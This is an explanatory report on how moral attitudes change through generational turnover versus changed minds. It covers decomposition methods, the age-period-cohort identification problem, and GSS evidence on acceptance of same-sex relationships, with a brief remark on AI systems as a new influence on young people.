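# Generational Turnover and Changed Minds: How Moral Attitudes Shift, and What It Means for a Generation Raised with AI

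## Two ways a society's moral views can change

A society's average view on a moral question, such as whether people of different races should be allowed to marry, can shift because people change their minds. It can also shift even when nobody changes their mind, because older people die and younger people with different views reach adulthood. Sociologists and demographers call the second process cohort replacement, or more loosely, generational turnover.

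Suppose a country has 300 adults, and support for some moral view among its adults rises from 40 to 60 percent over twenty years. In that time, 100 of the original adults die, 100 young people turn eighteen, and the other 200 adults remain. Here are two ways the rise could happen.

| | Supporters at the start | Supporters twenty years later |
|---|---|---|
| **History A** | | |
| The 200 who live through the period | 105 | 105 |
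| The 100 who die, then the 100 who replace them | 15 | 75 |
| All 300 adults | 120 (40%) | 180 (60%) |
| **History B** | | |
| The 200 who live through the period | 80 | 140 |
| The 100 who die, then the 100 who replace them | 40 | 40 |
| All 300 adults | 120 (40%) | 180 (60%) |

In history A, none of the 200 survivors changes position. In history B, the newcomers hold the same mix of views as the people who died, and the whole rise comes from a net 60 survivors adopting the view. A pollster who interviewed every adult at both dates but published only the totals would report 40 and then 60 percent in either case. A bigger sample or a better-worded question would not show which history had occurred.

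*Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* (Kiley and Vaisey, 2020) opens with the decline in support for laws against interracial marriage. In 1972, over 40 percent of American adults supported such a law. Three decades later, so few did that the General Social Survey (GSS), the main long-running survey of American attitudes, dropped the question. These figures show a very large moral change, but they don't show how much of it came from people being persuaded and how much from older generations dying and younger ones replacing them.

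### Cohorts, and three reasons why people differ

In *Cohort Analysis*, the American demographer Norman Ryder (1968) defined a cohort as a set of people who experienced a significant event, such as marriage or a first job, during the same period. In this report the event is always birth, so a cohort is the people born in the same year or span of years. *Historical Statistics of the United States* lists, for example, the Depression-era generation, born from about 1910 to 1925, and Generation X, born from 1965 to 1980. Ryder wanted to reserve the word "generation" for the relation between parents and children, since people also use it for an era or a length of time.

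Survey researchers distinguish three sources of difference in attitudes. An age effect comes from how old people are. If people in every decade became stricter about drugs when their children were teenagers, that would be an age effect. A period effect comes from when the survey takes place. *Three ways to understand change* gives wars, epidemics and natural disasters as examples, because they affect everyone alive at the time. A cohort effect comes from when people were born, and usually from what was happening while they grew up. The same event can produce both a period effect and a cohort effect. A war may shift opinion at every age, and the shift may then fade among older people but last among those who were twenty at the time.

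Age, period and cohort effects are hard to separate because age is the current year minus the year of birth. If 75-year-olds in a 2026 survey accept some practice less than 25-year-olds do, the reason may be that they are old or that they were born in 1951, and one survey is not enough to tell which. Hardy and Willson point out in *Cohort Change* that repeating the survey creates another problem, because a cohort's members grow older at the same time as they enter a new period.

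Repeating a survey still helps a good deal. In a repeated cross-section, researchers ask a new sample the same questions each time, which lets them track people born in, say, the 1940s as a group. In a panel, they ask the same people again.

### Why a cohort's average can mislead about its members

Cohort replacement changes a population's average view as older cohorts die and younger ones with different views reach adulthood. Intracohort change is change over time in the average view of people born in the same years. Within-person change is a change in one individual's view, or a change of mind, and researchers can see it only by asking the same person twice. Many discussions confuse it with intracohort change.

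One reason for the difference is that individual changes can cancel out. In a cohort of 100 people, 50 might support some view. If ten supporters turn against it over ten years and ten opponents come to accept it, twenty people have changed their minds but the cohort's average has not moved. Hardy and Willson illustrate this with approval ratings, since a politician can hold a steady majority while most voters disapprove at one time or another. They call the amount of individual movement "gross change" and the movement of the total "net change." Ryder said explicitly that cohort analysis measures net change, which describes the aggregate without identifying which members moved.

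The other reason is that a cohort loses and gains members. Suppose 100 people aged seventy split evenly on a question, and 40 of them die in the next ten years. If 25 of the dead were opponents, perhaps because the opponents were poorer and in worse health, then 35 of the remaining 60 are supporters. The cohort's support has risen from 50 to 58 percent without anyone changing their mind. Migration also changes who is in a cohort. People born in 1970 who answer an American survey today include many who grew up elsewhere. In *Did Growing Up in the 1960's Leave a Permanent Mark on Attitudes*, the sociologist James Davis (2002) dropped every respondent older than 75 from his GSS analysis, because those who survive to such ages resemble their original cohort less and less.

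A cohort's line can therefore stay flat while many of its members change their minds, and it can rise when none of them do. Even a panel does not fully solve this problem, because a person who answers differently the second time may have been in a passing mood or have misread the question. Persistent change, meaning within-person change that lasts, is what matters for the long run.

### Mannheim and Ryder

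Philosophers wrote about generational turnover long before anyone had survey data. David Hume imagined humans succeeding one another like butterflies, with the old all disappearing at once and the young arriving together. Each generation could then choose its form of government without regard to its ancestors. Auguste Comte reasoned that longer lives would slow progress and shorter ones would speed it up, because lifespan determines how long the old can hold it back. Karl Mannheim recounted both ideas in *The Problem of Generations* (1928), but he thought reasoning like Comte's was too mechanical because it assumed that parents are always the conservative force.

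Mannheim imagined a society in which one generation lives forever and no other follows it. Any basic attitude established there would probably persist, and people would have to learn to forget. In real societies, forgetting happens as people die. New people also keep meeting the inherited culture for the first time, which Mannheim called "fresh contact", and they take from it what suits their situation.

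Mannheim argued that older people can't make fresh contact because their early impressions have settled into what feels like the natural view of the world, and they interpret later experiences through it. That first view still guides them even if they spend a lifetime rejecting it. He thought real questioning begins at around the age of 17. As an outward sign of when the first view becomes fixed, he cited the linguist Antoine Meillet's claim that a person's dialect stops changing after 25. This is suggestive, but it is an argument from analogy, and Mannheim had no repeated measurements of anyone's attitudes.

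Mannheim added two cautions that people often overlook when they discuss generations. The first is that a shared birth year does not by itself give people a common outlook. Young people in China and Germany around 1800 were the same age but had no formative experience in common. The second is that young people are not naturally progressive. Mannheim had seen old German liberals stand to the left of the student fraternities of his day. Cohort replacement can therefore move a society's views in any direction, including back towards those of earlier generations.

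Ryder turned this into a research programme in *The Cohort as a Concept in the Study of Social Change* (1965, reprinted 1985). He used the term "demographic metabolism" for the process by which a society outlasts its members, mainly through the arrival of a new birth cohort every year. Each arrival threatens the existing order a little and gives it a chance to change. Cohorts differ because the content of schooling changes, young people socialise each other, and each cohort lives through different historical events.

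In the 1968 article, Ryder also gave a non-psychological reason why adults resist change. They acquire spouses, children and employers, and each commitment gives them more to lose by breaking with convention. But he did not believe that people take their final form in youth, which would leave each year's new cohort as the only opening for change. He wrote that adults move through new settings all their lives, and that their capacity to rethink their norms deserves to be taken seriously. Kiley and Vaisey cite Mannheim and Ryder for the theory that opinion changes only through turnover, which is a much stronger claim than Ryder makes in this article.

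Davis gives a more moderate version that is easier to test. In this version, adolescents pick up the attitudes of their families and localities, and those backgrounds change slowly and steadily as parents get more schooling and more families live in towns. Later experience may shift every cohort's attitudes up or down, but the gaps between cohorts remain. Cohort replacement should therefore produce slow, nearly linear trends that eventually become large. Many writers add that a shock such as a war permanently affects the attitudes of people who are adolescents at the time. Davis noted that nearly everyone assumes this, but that he could find few direct tests and their results were mixed.

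### How open people stay

All of this depends on how open people remain to changing their attitudes after their formative years, the span from late childhood to early adulthood. Researchers have three rival accounts. *How are an individual's political values formed?* (2026) quotes two of them as worded by the psychologist Jon Krosnick and the sociologist Duane Alwin, who tested them against each other in 1989. On the impressionable years account, people are highly open to changing their attitudes in late adolescence and early adulthood, but this openness then drops steeply and stays low for the rest of their lives. On the increasing persistence account, people gradually become more resistant to change as they age. The third account, lifelong openness, holds that people stay about equally flexible at every age.

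If the impressionable years account is right, a long public campaign for a moral cause wins over people of about twenty but largely fails with their parents, so the country's average view moves mainly as the parents' cohorts die. Under increasing persistence, the parents change their views too, though less than their children, and the grandparents change less still, so replacement adds to a change already under way. Under lifelong openness, people of all ages change their views about equally, so cohorts would differ little and turnover would contribute little.

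The accounts describe tendencies, and the same one need not hold for every subject. A person could have a settled view on abortion at 25 and still be open-minded at 60 about a question that had never come up before.

### Speed and reversal

Generational turnover is slow. Hardy and Willson give American life expectancy in 1999 as 74 years for men and 79 for women. Counting adulthood from eighteen, that is a little under 60 adult years, so in a population of steady size about one adult in sixty, or 1.7 percent, dies each year and is replaced by someone turning eighteen. Migration and uneven birth rates will change this rate somewhat. As Comte suspected, longer lives would slow turnover, and ten more years of life would lower the rate to about 1.5 percent.

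The yearly effect on opinion is this rate multiplied by the gap in support between those who arrive and those who leave. In history A the gap was very large, at 60 points (75 percent support against 15), and it moved the population by one point a year. With a gap of 20 points, the same 20-point rise would take about sixty years. Opinion can move faster when people change their minds. If enough people respond to the same events or arguments, a population can change by 20 points in a few years.

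Change that happens because adults change their minds can also reverse just as quickly. Kiley and Vaisey describe an active updating model, in which an adult's new view lasts until circumstances change again. If most adults update this way, a society's views can shift in either direction as circumstances change. They contrast this with a settled dispositions model, in which adults' views fluctuate but return to a fixed personal baseline. If most adults fit that model, a view that arrived with new cohorts will last as long as those cohorts live. Reversing it through turnover would take several more decades, as new cohorts with different views replaced them.

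But the way a shift came about does not fully determine how it could end. Young people may bring a new view into the population and still be willing to drop it at forty. Whether replacement makes a moral change hard to reverse depends on how open those cohorts remain to changing their minds. Surveys that show only where the change came from do not measure that openness.

Ryder listed changes in who socialises the young among the important sources of social change, giving the example of authority moving from the family to the school. AI systems that answer children's questions and keep adolescents company may be another such change. If they shift the moral views of people in their formative years, those cohorts may carry the shift through life, or later persuasion may undo it.

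## How repeated surveys separate turnover from changed minds

A pollster can't tell history A from history B using national totals alone, but can usually do so by also recording each respondent's year of birth and tracking each cohort from survey to survey. If the country's average rises while each cohort's average stays about level, the rise comes from turnover. If the cohorts' averages rise too, turnover can't explain all of the rise.

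### Firebaugh's decomposition

In 1989 the sociologist Glenn Firebaugh published a simple method, called linear decomposition, for turning this comparison into two numbers. Kranjac and Wagmiller applied it to GSS data from 1973 to 2018 in *Attitudinal Change, Cohort Replacement, and the Liberalization of Attitudes about Same-sex Relationships* (2021).

They began by pooling the surveys and giving each answer a number: 1 for respondents who called same-sex relations "not wrong at all" and 0 for everyone else. The average of these numbers is the share of people who fully accept such relations. They then ran a linear regression, which finds the straight-line formula that best predicts the answers from the survey year and the respondent's year of birth. The regression gives two slopes. The year slope is the yearly rise in support among people with the same year of birth. The birth-year slope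 is the difference in support, within a single survey, between people born one year apart. Two multiplications finish the job:

intracohort change = year slope × years between the first and last surveys

cohort replacement = birth-year slope × rise in the respondents' mean year of birth

Suppose a survey in an invented country asks about some practice repeatedly over 16 years. The year slope is 1.3 percentage points and the birth-year slope is 0.5 points. The average respondent in the last survey was born 14 years later than the average respondent in the first. Intracohort change is then 1.3 × 16 = 20.8 points, and cohort replacement is 0.5 × 14 = 7.0 points. The total is 27.8 points, about three-quarters of it from intracohort change.

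The mean year of birth rose by 14 years rather than 16 because the average adult was two years older at the end. Mean year of birth is the survey year minus mean age, so it would have risen by one year per year if the mix of ages had stayed the same.

The replacement part agrees with the earlier turnover arithmetic. If adult life lasts about 60 years, new adults are born about 60 years after the people they replace. At 0.5 points per birth year, the two groups differ by 30 points, so replacing one adult in sixty each year moves the total by half a point a year.

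The two parts may not add up to the change the surveys recorded. The regression fits one straight line to all the surveys, while the recorded change compares only the first and the last. If the first sample was unusually strict, or if opinion moved along a curve, the line will miss the endpoints. For 1973 to 1991, Kranjac and Wagmiller got +4.8 points from replacement and −4.6 from intracohort change, a total of +0.2, but acceptance in the surveys rose by 3.5 points. Percentage shares are not much use here, since replacement would account for 137 percent of the change.

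In *Visualizing the Dynamics of Opinion Change*, Keskinturk splits a change in opinion into three parts that add up exactly to the total: the change in the population's composition, the change within groups, and an interaction between the two. Suppose older cohorts shrink from 60 to 40 percent of adults while their support rises from 20 to 30 percent, and younger cohorts grow from 40 to 60 percent while theirs rises from 50 to 70. Total support goes from 32 to 54 percent. The new mix of cohorts alone would have added 6 points, and the changes within cohorts alone would have added 14. The remaining 2 points arise because support rose most in the group that grew. Keskinturk found that this interaction was negligible in data on laws against interracial marriage.

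The estimated share of change due to cohort replacement also depends on how answers are coded. When Kranjac and Wagmiller kept all four answer categories instead of reducing them to two, that share rose from 37 to 45 percent for the period from 1973 to 2018. They describe the change within cohorts as individual change, but the method cannot show this because it measures only changes in cohorts' averages.

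### The identification problem

Firebaugh's regression leaves out age. Anyone who suspects that people grow stricter as they get older will want to put it in, and at that point the method runs into what statisticians call the age-period-cohort identification problem. Write the age, period and cohort slopes as *a*, *p* and *c*:

support = constant + *a* × age + *p* × survey year + *c* × birth year

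Now pick any number *v*, add it to the age slope and the cohort slope, and subtract it from the period slope. Predicted support changes by

*v* × age − *v* × survey year + *v* × birth year = *v* × (age + birth year − survey year) = 0

because age plus birth year equals the survey year. Every value of *v* therefore gives the same prediction for every respondent and fits the data equally well. A larger sample would not help, since the same equation holds for the new respondents.

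In *Thoughts on new statistical procedures for age-period-cohort analyses*, the statistician Andrew Gelman (2008) imagines three trends in American party loyalty. Everyone becomes 1 percent more likely to be a Democrat with each calendar year, each person becomes 1 percent more likely to be a Republican with each year of age, and each cohort is 1 percent more Republican than the one born a year before. The three trends cancel exactly, so they would not show up in any survey.

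Leaving age out of the regression only hides the problem. Since age is survey year minus birth year, the equation above can also take this form:

support = constant + (*a* + *p*) × survey year + (*c* − *a*) × birth year

Firebaugh's regression estimates two slopes, one for change within cohorts and one for cohort replacement. *The Anatomy of Cohort Analysis* (Fosse and Winship 2023) shows that all models of this type estimate these two slopes. The within-cohort slope mixes period effects with age effects, because the members of a cohort get older as the years pass. The replacement slope mixes cohort effects with age effects, because people born later are younger in any one survey.

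The invented country's slopes of 1.3 and 0.5 are compatible with all three rows below, and with any number of others. The contributions are in percentage points over the 16 years, during which mean age rose by 2 years and mean year of birth by 14.

| Assumed effect of ageing | *a* | *p* | *c* | From the rise in mean age | From period effects | From cohort effects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
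| None | 0 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 0 | 20.8 | 7.0 | 27.8 |
| Lowers support | −0.5 | 1.8 | 0 | −1.0 | 28.8 | 0 | 27.8 |
| Raises support | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 16.0 | 11.2 | 27.8 |

Firebaugh's method gives 20.8 and 7.0 in every row. This is correct as accounting even in the second row, where the people who died were less accepting than the people who replaced them. But in that row the newcomers are more accepting only because they are young. Ageing lowers every cohort's acceptance by half a point a year, and turnover only offsets this loss. At seventy, today's twenty-year-olds would hold the same views as any other cohort would at seventy in that year. The second and third rows therefore have very different implications for whether a young cohort will keep its views through life, and the decomposition can't show which row is right.

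Kranjac and Wagmiller's figure of −4.6 points for 1973 to 1991 is ambiguous in the same way. They write that cohorts became less accepting as they aged, but a less tolerant public mood in the 1980s would have produced the same figure.

Following the same individuals does not remove the difficulty either. Fosse and Winship (2019) point out in *Analyzing Age-Period-Cohort Data* that a panel study of one cohort measures *a* + *p*, since its members age while the times change. A single survey that compares old and young measures *a* − *c*.

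The problem affects only straight-line trends, though. Researchers can estimate bends and jumps without any outside assumption. For example, they can detect when acceptance jumps in every cohort in a single year, or when people born in the 1940s stand out from the cohorts on either side of them.

### What each remedy assumes

Ryder advised leaving the puzzle alone. Fosse and Winship quote him calling it "a question without an answer", and they build a purely descriptive method on his approach. The method describes how each cohort changes over time as it ages, and how each new cohort differs from the previous one at the same age. In the invented country, each cohort becomes 1.3 points more accepting each year, and each new cohort is 1.8 points more accepting than the previous one was at the same age. Both figures are the same in all three rows of the table.

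They advise against regressions like Firebaugh's for this purpose. The birth-year slope compares people of different ages in the same survey instead of cohorts at the same age, and leaving out the nonlinear part of age's effect biases both slopes. The second objection applies whatever the aim, but the first seems less serious if the aim is only to account for a change in the national average, because the effect of turnover depends on the gap between old and young at a given moment.

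To separate age, period and cohort effects, researchers have to make an assumption that doesn't come from the data. To read Firebaugh's two parts as pure period and cohort effects, they must assume that age has no effect. They can partly test this by looking for bends in the age pattern, but they can't test its slope, which matters most.

In the 1970s and 1980s the usual remedy was to assume that two neighbouring groups were identical, for instance by giving people aged 20–24 and 25–29 the same age effect. That single assumption fixes the age, period and cohort slopes. If those five years of ageing actually lower support by one point, the age slope is wrong by 0.2 points a year, or 12 points over a sixty-year adult life, and the period and cohort slopes are each wrong by 0.2 points a year too. A different pair of groups would give different slopes but fit the data equally well, so a good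 fit doesn't show that the assumption is right.

#### The intrinsic estimator

More recent methods make the choice automatically. The intrinsic estimator, which the statistician Wenjiang Fu, the sociologist Kenneth Land and their co-authors have promoted, selects the solution whose coefficients have the smallest sum of squares from all those that fit the data equally well. Applied to the three slopes of the invented country, this rule gives about 0.27 for age, 1.03 for period and 0.77 for cohort, close to the third row of the table. The result is closer to that row than to the second because the third row's numbers are smaller, but nothing about how people form moral views makes the third row more likely to be correct.

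The full estimator uses a separate effect for each age group, survey year and cohort, so its answer also varies with the number of surveys and the way the researcher codes the groups. Its supporters stress that it is unbiased, meaning that its estimates would average out to the right value over many samples. Bijlsma and colleagues summarise the sociologist Liying Luo's objection that the estimates may be unbiased under the constraint the method imposes, but don't reflect the true age, period and cohort effects. This is a strong objection, and Fosse and Winship likewise see no reason to think that any estimator of this family reliably estimates the actual effects, which most readers of such a study want to know.

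#### Hierarchical models

Hierarchical age-period-cohort models fit a smooth curve for age and treat survey years and cohorts as random departures from it, centred on zero. Fosse and Winship report that this nearly always flattens the cohort trend. There are usually more cohorts than survey years, so a given slope requires more total variation among the cohort effects than among the period effects, and the model favours the solution with less variation. Fosse and Winship ran such models on GSS questions about political independence, trust in other people and vocabulary, and the cohort slope was about zero each time. Using this model to test whether cohort replacement has a lasting effect therefore largely assumes that it doesn't.

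Researchers still use hierarchical models to try to separate age, period and cohort effects. In *Shifting Social Dispositions, Stable Prosocial Traits*, McCarthy, Gong and colleagues (2026) fitted them to personality tests that 773,714 people took between 1993 and 2023, with the stated aim of resolving the linear dependence among the three. They found that people born from 1995 to 2012 were more anxious and less gregarious than earlier generations. As a check, they compared members of different generations at the same age. But people born fifteen years apart reach the same age fifteen years apart, so this comparison measures cohort and period effects together. McCarthy and colleagues consider the period effects small, but their estimate of those effects also comes from the hierarchical model.

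#### Measured causes

Another approach is to measure the causes that age, period and cohort stand for. A researcher might replace the survey year with the unemployment rate, or include each person's schooling as one reason why cohorts differ. If these measures cover every way that at least one of the three affects attitudes, the researcher can estimate all three effects. This is hard to achieve for moral attitudes, whose causes might include friendships, television, sermons and court rulings. The bends offer a partial test. If the survey year still shows unexplained jumps after the researcher has allowed for the measured causes, at least one cause is missing.

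#### Bounds

Fosse and Winship (2019), in *Bounding Analyses of Age-Period-Cohort Effects*, look for the range of answers compatible with a stated assumption instead of an exact answer. In the invented country, if we assume that ageing does not make people more accepting, the age slope can't be above zero. If we also assume that later cohorts are not less accepting than earlier ones when age and period are held equal, the age slope can't be below −0.5, because that would make the cohort slope negative. The period slope is then between 1.3 and 1.8, and the cohort slope between 0 and 0.5. Over the 16 years, cohort effects contributed between 0 and 7 points, and period effects between 20.8 and 28.8. Someone who believes that ageing makes people more accepting would instead conclude that replacement contributed at least 7 points.

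Stronger assumptions narrow the range. For American homicide rates, Fosse and Winship assumed that the effect of age rises through adolescence and falls after young adulthood, which left only a small range of possible period and cohort slopes. They also assumed that the period effect did not fall during the crack epidemic of the late 1980s, which determined the slopes almost completely. Criminologists have good evidence for that age pattern, but the evidence about age and moral attitudes is much weaker because the three accounts of how open people stay to change are still in dispute. The bounds for moral attitudes will therefore often be wide, but the assumption behind them is explicit, so a reader who rejects it can recalculate them.

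Gelman similarly agrees that no general solution exists, but thinks some constraints are more sensible than others. He would prefer a framework for imposing sensible constraints to a single automatic procedure. For party loyalty, he suggests assuming no overall period trend. That assumption would be a poor one in the invented country, because it implies that people become 1.3 points more accepting with each year of ageing, or 65 points over fifty years.

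### Choice of period, population make-up and survey mode

Linear decomposition gives one yearly rate for the whole span of surveys and for every cohort. Over a long span, that rate can average periods that had little in common. The sociologist Norval Glenn criticised such methods for depending on the length of time they cover, and Kranjac and Wagmiller responded by splitting their data into three periods. The intracohort part was negative in the first period and strongly positive in the last, a difference that a single figure for 1973 to 2018 would have hidden. They concede that any choice of dividing years is arbitrary. Shorter periods also contain fewer surveys, so one odd sample affects the slopes more.

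Later American cohorts also differ from earlier ones in make-up, with more schooling and a different mix of religions and ethnicities. When Kranjac and Wagmiller controlled for race and ethnicity, family structure, region, education, political views and religious attendance, the replacement part fell by 46 percent over the whole span and by 60 to 70 percent within the separate periods. The intracohort part changed by only 6 to 8 percent.

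Turnover can still account for the half of the replacement effect that the adjustment removes. If people born in 1980 are more accepting than people born in 1920 partly because more of them went to college, the population still becomes more accepting as the younger group replaces the older one. The adjustment helps explain why cohorts differ. It may also remove too much, because moral attitudes can shape political views and churchgoing as well as be shaped by them. For example, a person who comes to accept same-sex relationships may leave a church that condemns them.

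The calculation also depends on the survey's mix of cohorts matching the population's. If older people increasingly refused to take part, the respondents' mean year of birth would rise faster than the population's, and replacement would look larger than it was. Gummer (2019), in *Assessing Trends and Decomposing Change*, checked the main general social surveys of the United States and Germany from 1980 to 2012 for this kind of bias and found it fairly low and stable in both countries.

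Since then the GSS has changed how it collects answers. NORC, the research organisation at the University of Chicago that runs the survey, interviewed people mainly face to face from 1972 to 2018. Because of the pandemic, it relied mainly on a web questionnaire in 2021, and in 2022 and 2024 it combined face-to-face, web and telephone responses. People may answer a moral question differently on a screen than in front of an interviewer. NORC's *What's New in 2024* asks researchers to warn readers that differences between these three surveys and earlier ones may reflect the new methods as well as real changes in opinion.

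*Mode Effects and Temporal Continuity in the General Social Survey*, a preprint, compares answers to 143 attitude questions in 2022 and 2024 with those from 2016 and 2018. Face-to-face and telephone answers were closer to the earlier results on 70 percent of the questions, and web answers on the other 30 percent. The pattern remained after weighting gave both groups the same demographic profile. Answers closer to the earlier results aren't necessarily more honest, since opinion may really have moved, and people may have been telling interviewers what they thought sounded respectable all along.

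An experiment within the survey should help sort this out. In 2022 and again in 2024, NORC randomly assigned people either to be asked first for a face-to-face interview or to be invited first to complete the web questionnaire. Random assignment makes the two groups alike at the outset, so a difference in their answers must come from the survey method or from who agreed to take part in each group.

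In a decomposition, a change of survey method looks much like a change of mind because it affects every cohort in the same year. If web questionnaires draw more accepting answers at every age, the regression will attribute most of the increase to intracohort change. If young people are also more likely to answer online, the birth-year slope will steepen and the part attributed to cohort replacement will grow too. Studies whose data end in 2018, such as Kranjac and Wagmiller's, avoid this problem.

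## Same-sex relationships and marriage: what the surveys show

In 1988, 11.6 percent of American adults thought same-sex couples should have the right to marry. By 2016, 59.2 percent did. In *Moving a Mountain*, Rosenfeld (2017) compared this rise with changes on about 670 attitude questions from the GSS and the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey of voters. He used every question that interviewers had asked at least three times over at least ten years, and found none on which opinion had changed more or faster. Opinion on abortion changed much less, which is more typical. In 1972, 48.9 percent of Americans thought a poor woman who could not afford more children should have access to a legal abortion, and in 2016, 43.9 percent did.

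The rise in support for same-sex marriage was also too fast for turnover alone to explain. Burge (2019) reports GSS support at 12.4 percent in 1988, 29.6 in 2004, 46.4 in 2010, 56.5 in 2014 and about two-thirds in 2018. From 2004 onwards, support grew by at least 2.5 points a year. With about 1.7 percent of adults replaced each year, turnover could produce that growth only if the newcomers were almost 150 points more supportive than the people who died, which is impossible because the gap cannot exceed 100 points.

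### Turnover and changed minds from 1973 to 2018

Most of the earlier, slower part of the rise came from people changing their minds rather than from turnover. Baunach (2011), in *Decomposing Trends in Attitudes Toward Gay Marriage, 1988–2006*, found that opposition fell from 71 to 52 percent over those years, and that about two-thirds of the fall came from change within cohorts. She later told the radio station KCUR (2013) that the trend had continued in the 2010 survey, with disapproval down by almost half since 1988.

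Researchers can also ask people whether they have changed their minds. In Pew Research Center's *Growing Support for Gay Marriage* (2013), 14 percent of Americans said they had changed their minds and now supported same-sex marriage. They made up 28 percent of its supporters. Pew considered these changes of mind and the arrival of the Millennial generation equally important, which attributes more of the shift to turnover than Baunach's estimate of one-third. But the two results cover different years, and Pew relied on people's memories. Someone who opposed same-sex marriage in 1995 without thinking much about it may not remember opposing it.

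Kranjac and Wagmiller's study covers a longer period because it uses an older GSS question, about whether sexual relations between two adults of the same sex are wrong. It draws on answers from 39,772 people. The share answering "not wrong at all" rose only from 11.8 percent in 1973 to 13.6 percent in 1990, then reached 58.3 percent in 2018. The table gives the study's results in percentage points, with yearly averages calculated from them.

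| Period | Rise in the surveys | Cohort replacement | Intracohort change | Replacement per year | Intracohort per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1973–1991 | 3.5 | +4.8 | −4.6 | +0.27 | −0.26 |
| 1991–2002 | 16.9 | +4.9 | +9.6 | +0.45 | +0.87 |
| 2002–2018 | 26.6 | +8.2 | +21.0 | +0.51 | +1.31 |
| 1973–2018 | 47.0 | +17.4 | +27.2 | +0.39 | +0.60 |

The text of Kranjac and Wagmiller's article gives the total rise as 37.0 points, but this looks like a slip. Their table gives 47.0, which is also the sum of the three periods, and 37.0 is the percentage of the change they attribute to replacement.

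Turnover pushed acceptance up in all three periods, by a quarter of a point a year at first and by half a point later. Turnover alone would have raised acceptance from about 12 percent in 1973 to about 30 percent in 2018, a large change but well short of the 58 percent that the GSS recorded. The rest came from change within cohorts, which went from −0.26 points a year before 1991 to +1.31 after 2002.

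The swing is also easier to interpret than the early fall alone, which could reflect either ageing or the public mood. A steady effect of ageing would have pushed attitudes in the same direction before and after 1991. Unless the effect of ageing changed, the swing of more than 1.5 points a year must have come from a change in the public mood.

The gap between old and young seems to have widened as well. Within a single survey, acceptance was 0.28 percentage points higher for each later year of birth in the first period and 0.56 points higher in the last. Part of the reason is that acceptance can't fall below zero, so when only one person in eight accepts something, the old can't be far below the young.

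Kranjac and Wagmiller also ran the analysis on the odds of acceptance, meaning the number of people who accept divided by the number who don't. On this measure the gaps between cohorts stayed about the same, as in Davis's model, instead of widening. Being born one year later raised the odds by about 2.7 percent in the first period, 2.9 percent in the second and 2.5 percent in the third.

### Why people of every age changed their views

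A general shift toward liberal views can't explain the change, because opinion on abortion and most other questions barely moved. Rosenfeld therefore looks for causes specific to gay people, which took effect in the early 1990s and affected every birth cohort.

#### Political leaders

One possible cause he suggests is Bill Clinton's 1992 presidential campaign. Until then, according to Rosenfeld, politicians and religious leaders who mentioned gay people at all were hostile to them. Most heterosexual Americans didn't knowingly have a gay friend or relative, so they had little else to go on. Clinton campaigned on promises of gay rights, and opinion began to turn that year in every birth cohort. If Clinton did change opinion, he did it through what he said as a candidate, because as president he signed two laws that set gay rights back: Don't Ask, Don't Tell, which required gay soldiers to hide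 their sexuality, and the Defense of Marriage Act.

The evidence for this is a coincidence in time. The GSS has no answers on same-sex relations for 1992, so its data can only place the turn somewhere between 1991 and 1993. Politicians also follow voters. By the time Barack Obama endorsed same-sex marriage, close to half the country already supported it. This is less of a problem in Clinton's case, because he spoke up when very few voters agreed.

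#### Contact with openly gay people

Rosenfeld's other possible explanation is that more gay people came out. In *Newsweek* polls, the share of Americans who said they had a gay friend rose sharply in the 1990s, and people with gay friends were more likely to approve of gay rights. Psychologists have long argued that personal contact between groups reduces prejudice. Contact may work especially well here because people usually get to know someone before learning that he or she is gay, whereas they notice a difference in race at the first meeting. Contact would also explain why the change reached older cohorts, since gay people come out to their parents and bosses as well as their friends.

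The Society Pages' *Same Sex Different Attitudes* reports that in Pew's 2013 survey, about a third of people who had changed their minds gave knowing someone gay as a reason.

But gay people choose whom to tell, and they are more likely to tell friends who will take it well. Accepting people would then know more openly gay people even if contact changed no one's attitudes. For this reason, *Changing Attitudes Toward Same Sex Marriage* (2021) treats it as an open question whether contact increased support for same-sex marriage, even though many studies find that the two are correlated. Contact probably increased support somewhat, but these correlations don't show by how much.

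#### Arguments about rights

Campaigners also changed the subject of the argument. In the 1980s it was mostly about religion and sexual morality, and by the 2000s it was increasingly about equal treatment under the law. A churchgoer could accept the case for equal treatment and still believe that gay sex is a sin. Kranjac and Wagmiller cite experiments in which people became more accepting of marriage rights after reading appeals that questioned whether the issue was a religious one. Such experiments show cause and effect, unlike the studies of contact, but an answer given minutes after reading an appeal may not last. The campaigners' opponents also had arguments and, as Rosenfeld points out, far more money and organisation, so something besides the availability of the rights argument must have made people more willing to listen to it.

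The sociologist Peter Hart-Brinson suggests in *The Gay Marriage Generation* (2018) that older Americans had learned to think of homosexuality as something people do, while younger ones grew up thinking of it as something people are. If it is something people are, refusing them marriage looks like discrimination rather than disapproval of a behaviour. This explains the gap between cohorts better than it explains why older cohorts changed their views, and not everyone who grew up at the same time drew the same conclusion.

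#### Changes in the law

In 2004, Massachusetts became the first state to allow same-sex marriage, more than ten years after opinion had begun to turn. Legalisation didn't start the change, though it may have sped it up. Acceptance of same-sex relations rose by 1.2 points a year from 1990 to 2004 and by 1.9 points a year after that. Kranjac and Wagmiller cite a study by Andrew Flores and Scott Barclay, who found that after a state legalised same-sex unions, its residents were much more likely to become more accepting than to become less so. One plausible reason is that predictions of harm to marriage and children lost credibility as couples married and little harm followed.

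The national figures give this explanation less support. In *Obergefell v. Hodges* (2015) the Supreme Court required every state to allow same-sex marriage. Support for it in the GSS rose by ten points in the four years to 2014 and by another ten in the four years to 2018, so the ruling made no visible difference to the pace. Kranjac and Wagmiller also mention a backlash in some states that had not passed their own law allowing same-sex marriage, where anti-gay feeling grew when legalisation came from the federal government.

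#### Turnover that sets off conformity

The explanations so far treat turnover and changed minds as separate processes. *Cultural Change, Slow and Fast* (Ronald Inglehart, Eduard Ponarin and Ronald C. Inglehart, 2017) argues that turnover can also lead people to change their minds. For decades, average acceptance rises slowly as new cohorts arrive with more accepting views. Older people's views stay the same, partly because most of the people around them also disapprove. Eventually enough people are accepting that disapproval becomes awkward. The social pressure that used to keep older people opposed then starts to push them towards acceptance, and average acceptance rises faster.

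If this is right, decompositions like Kranjac and Wagmiller's understate the importance of turnover. They count an older person's shift toward the new norm as intracohort change, even though that person would not have shifted if the younger cohorts had not arrived first.

The timing only partly fits the conformity theory. Older cohorts began to change their views in the early 1990s, when about one American in seven fully accepted same-sex relations, too few to make opponents feel outnumbered. Support for same-sex marriage grew fastest between 2004 and 2010, when it was still below half in the GSS. People may care more about the views of their children and colleagues than about the national average, and in some places most of those people would have become supportive much earlier. Conformity could well have sped up the change after 2004, but it's a poor explanation of how the change began.

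### The decline since 2022

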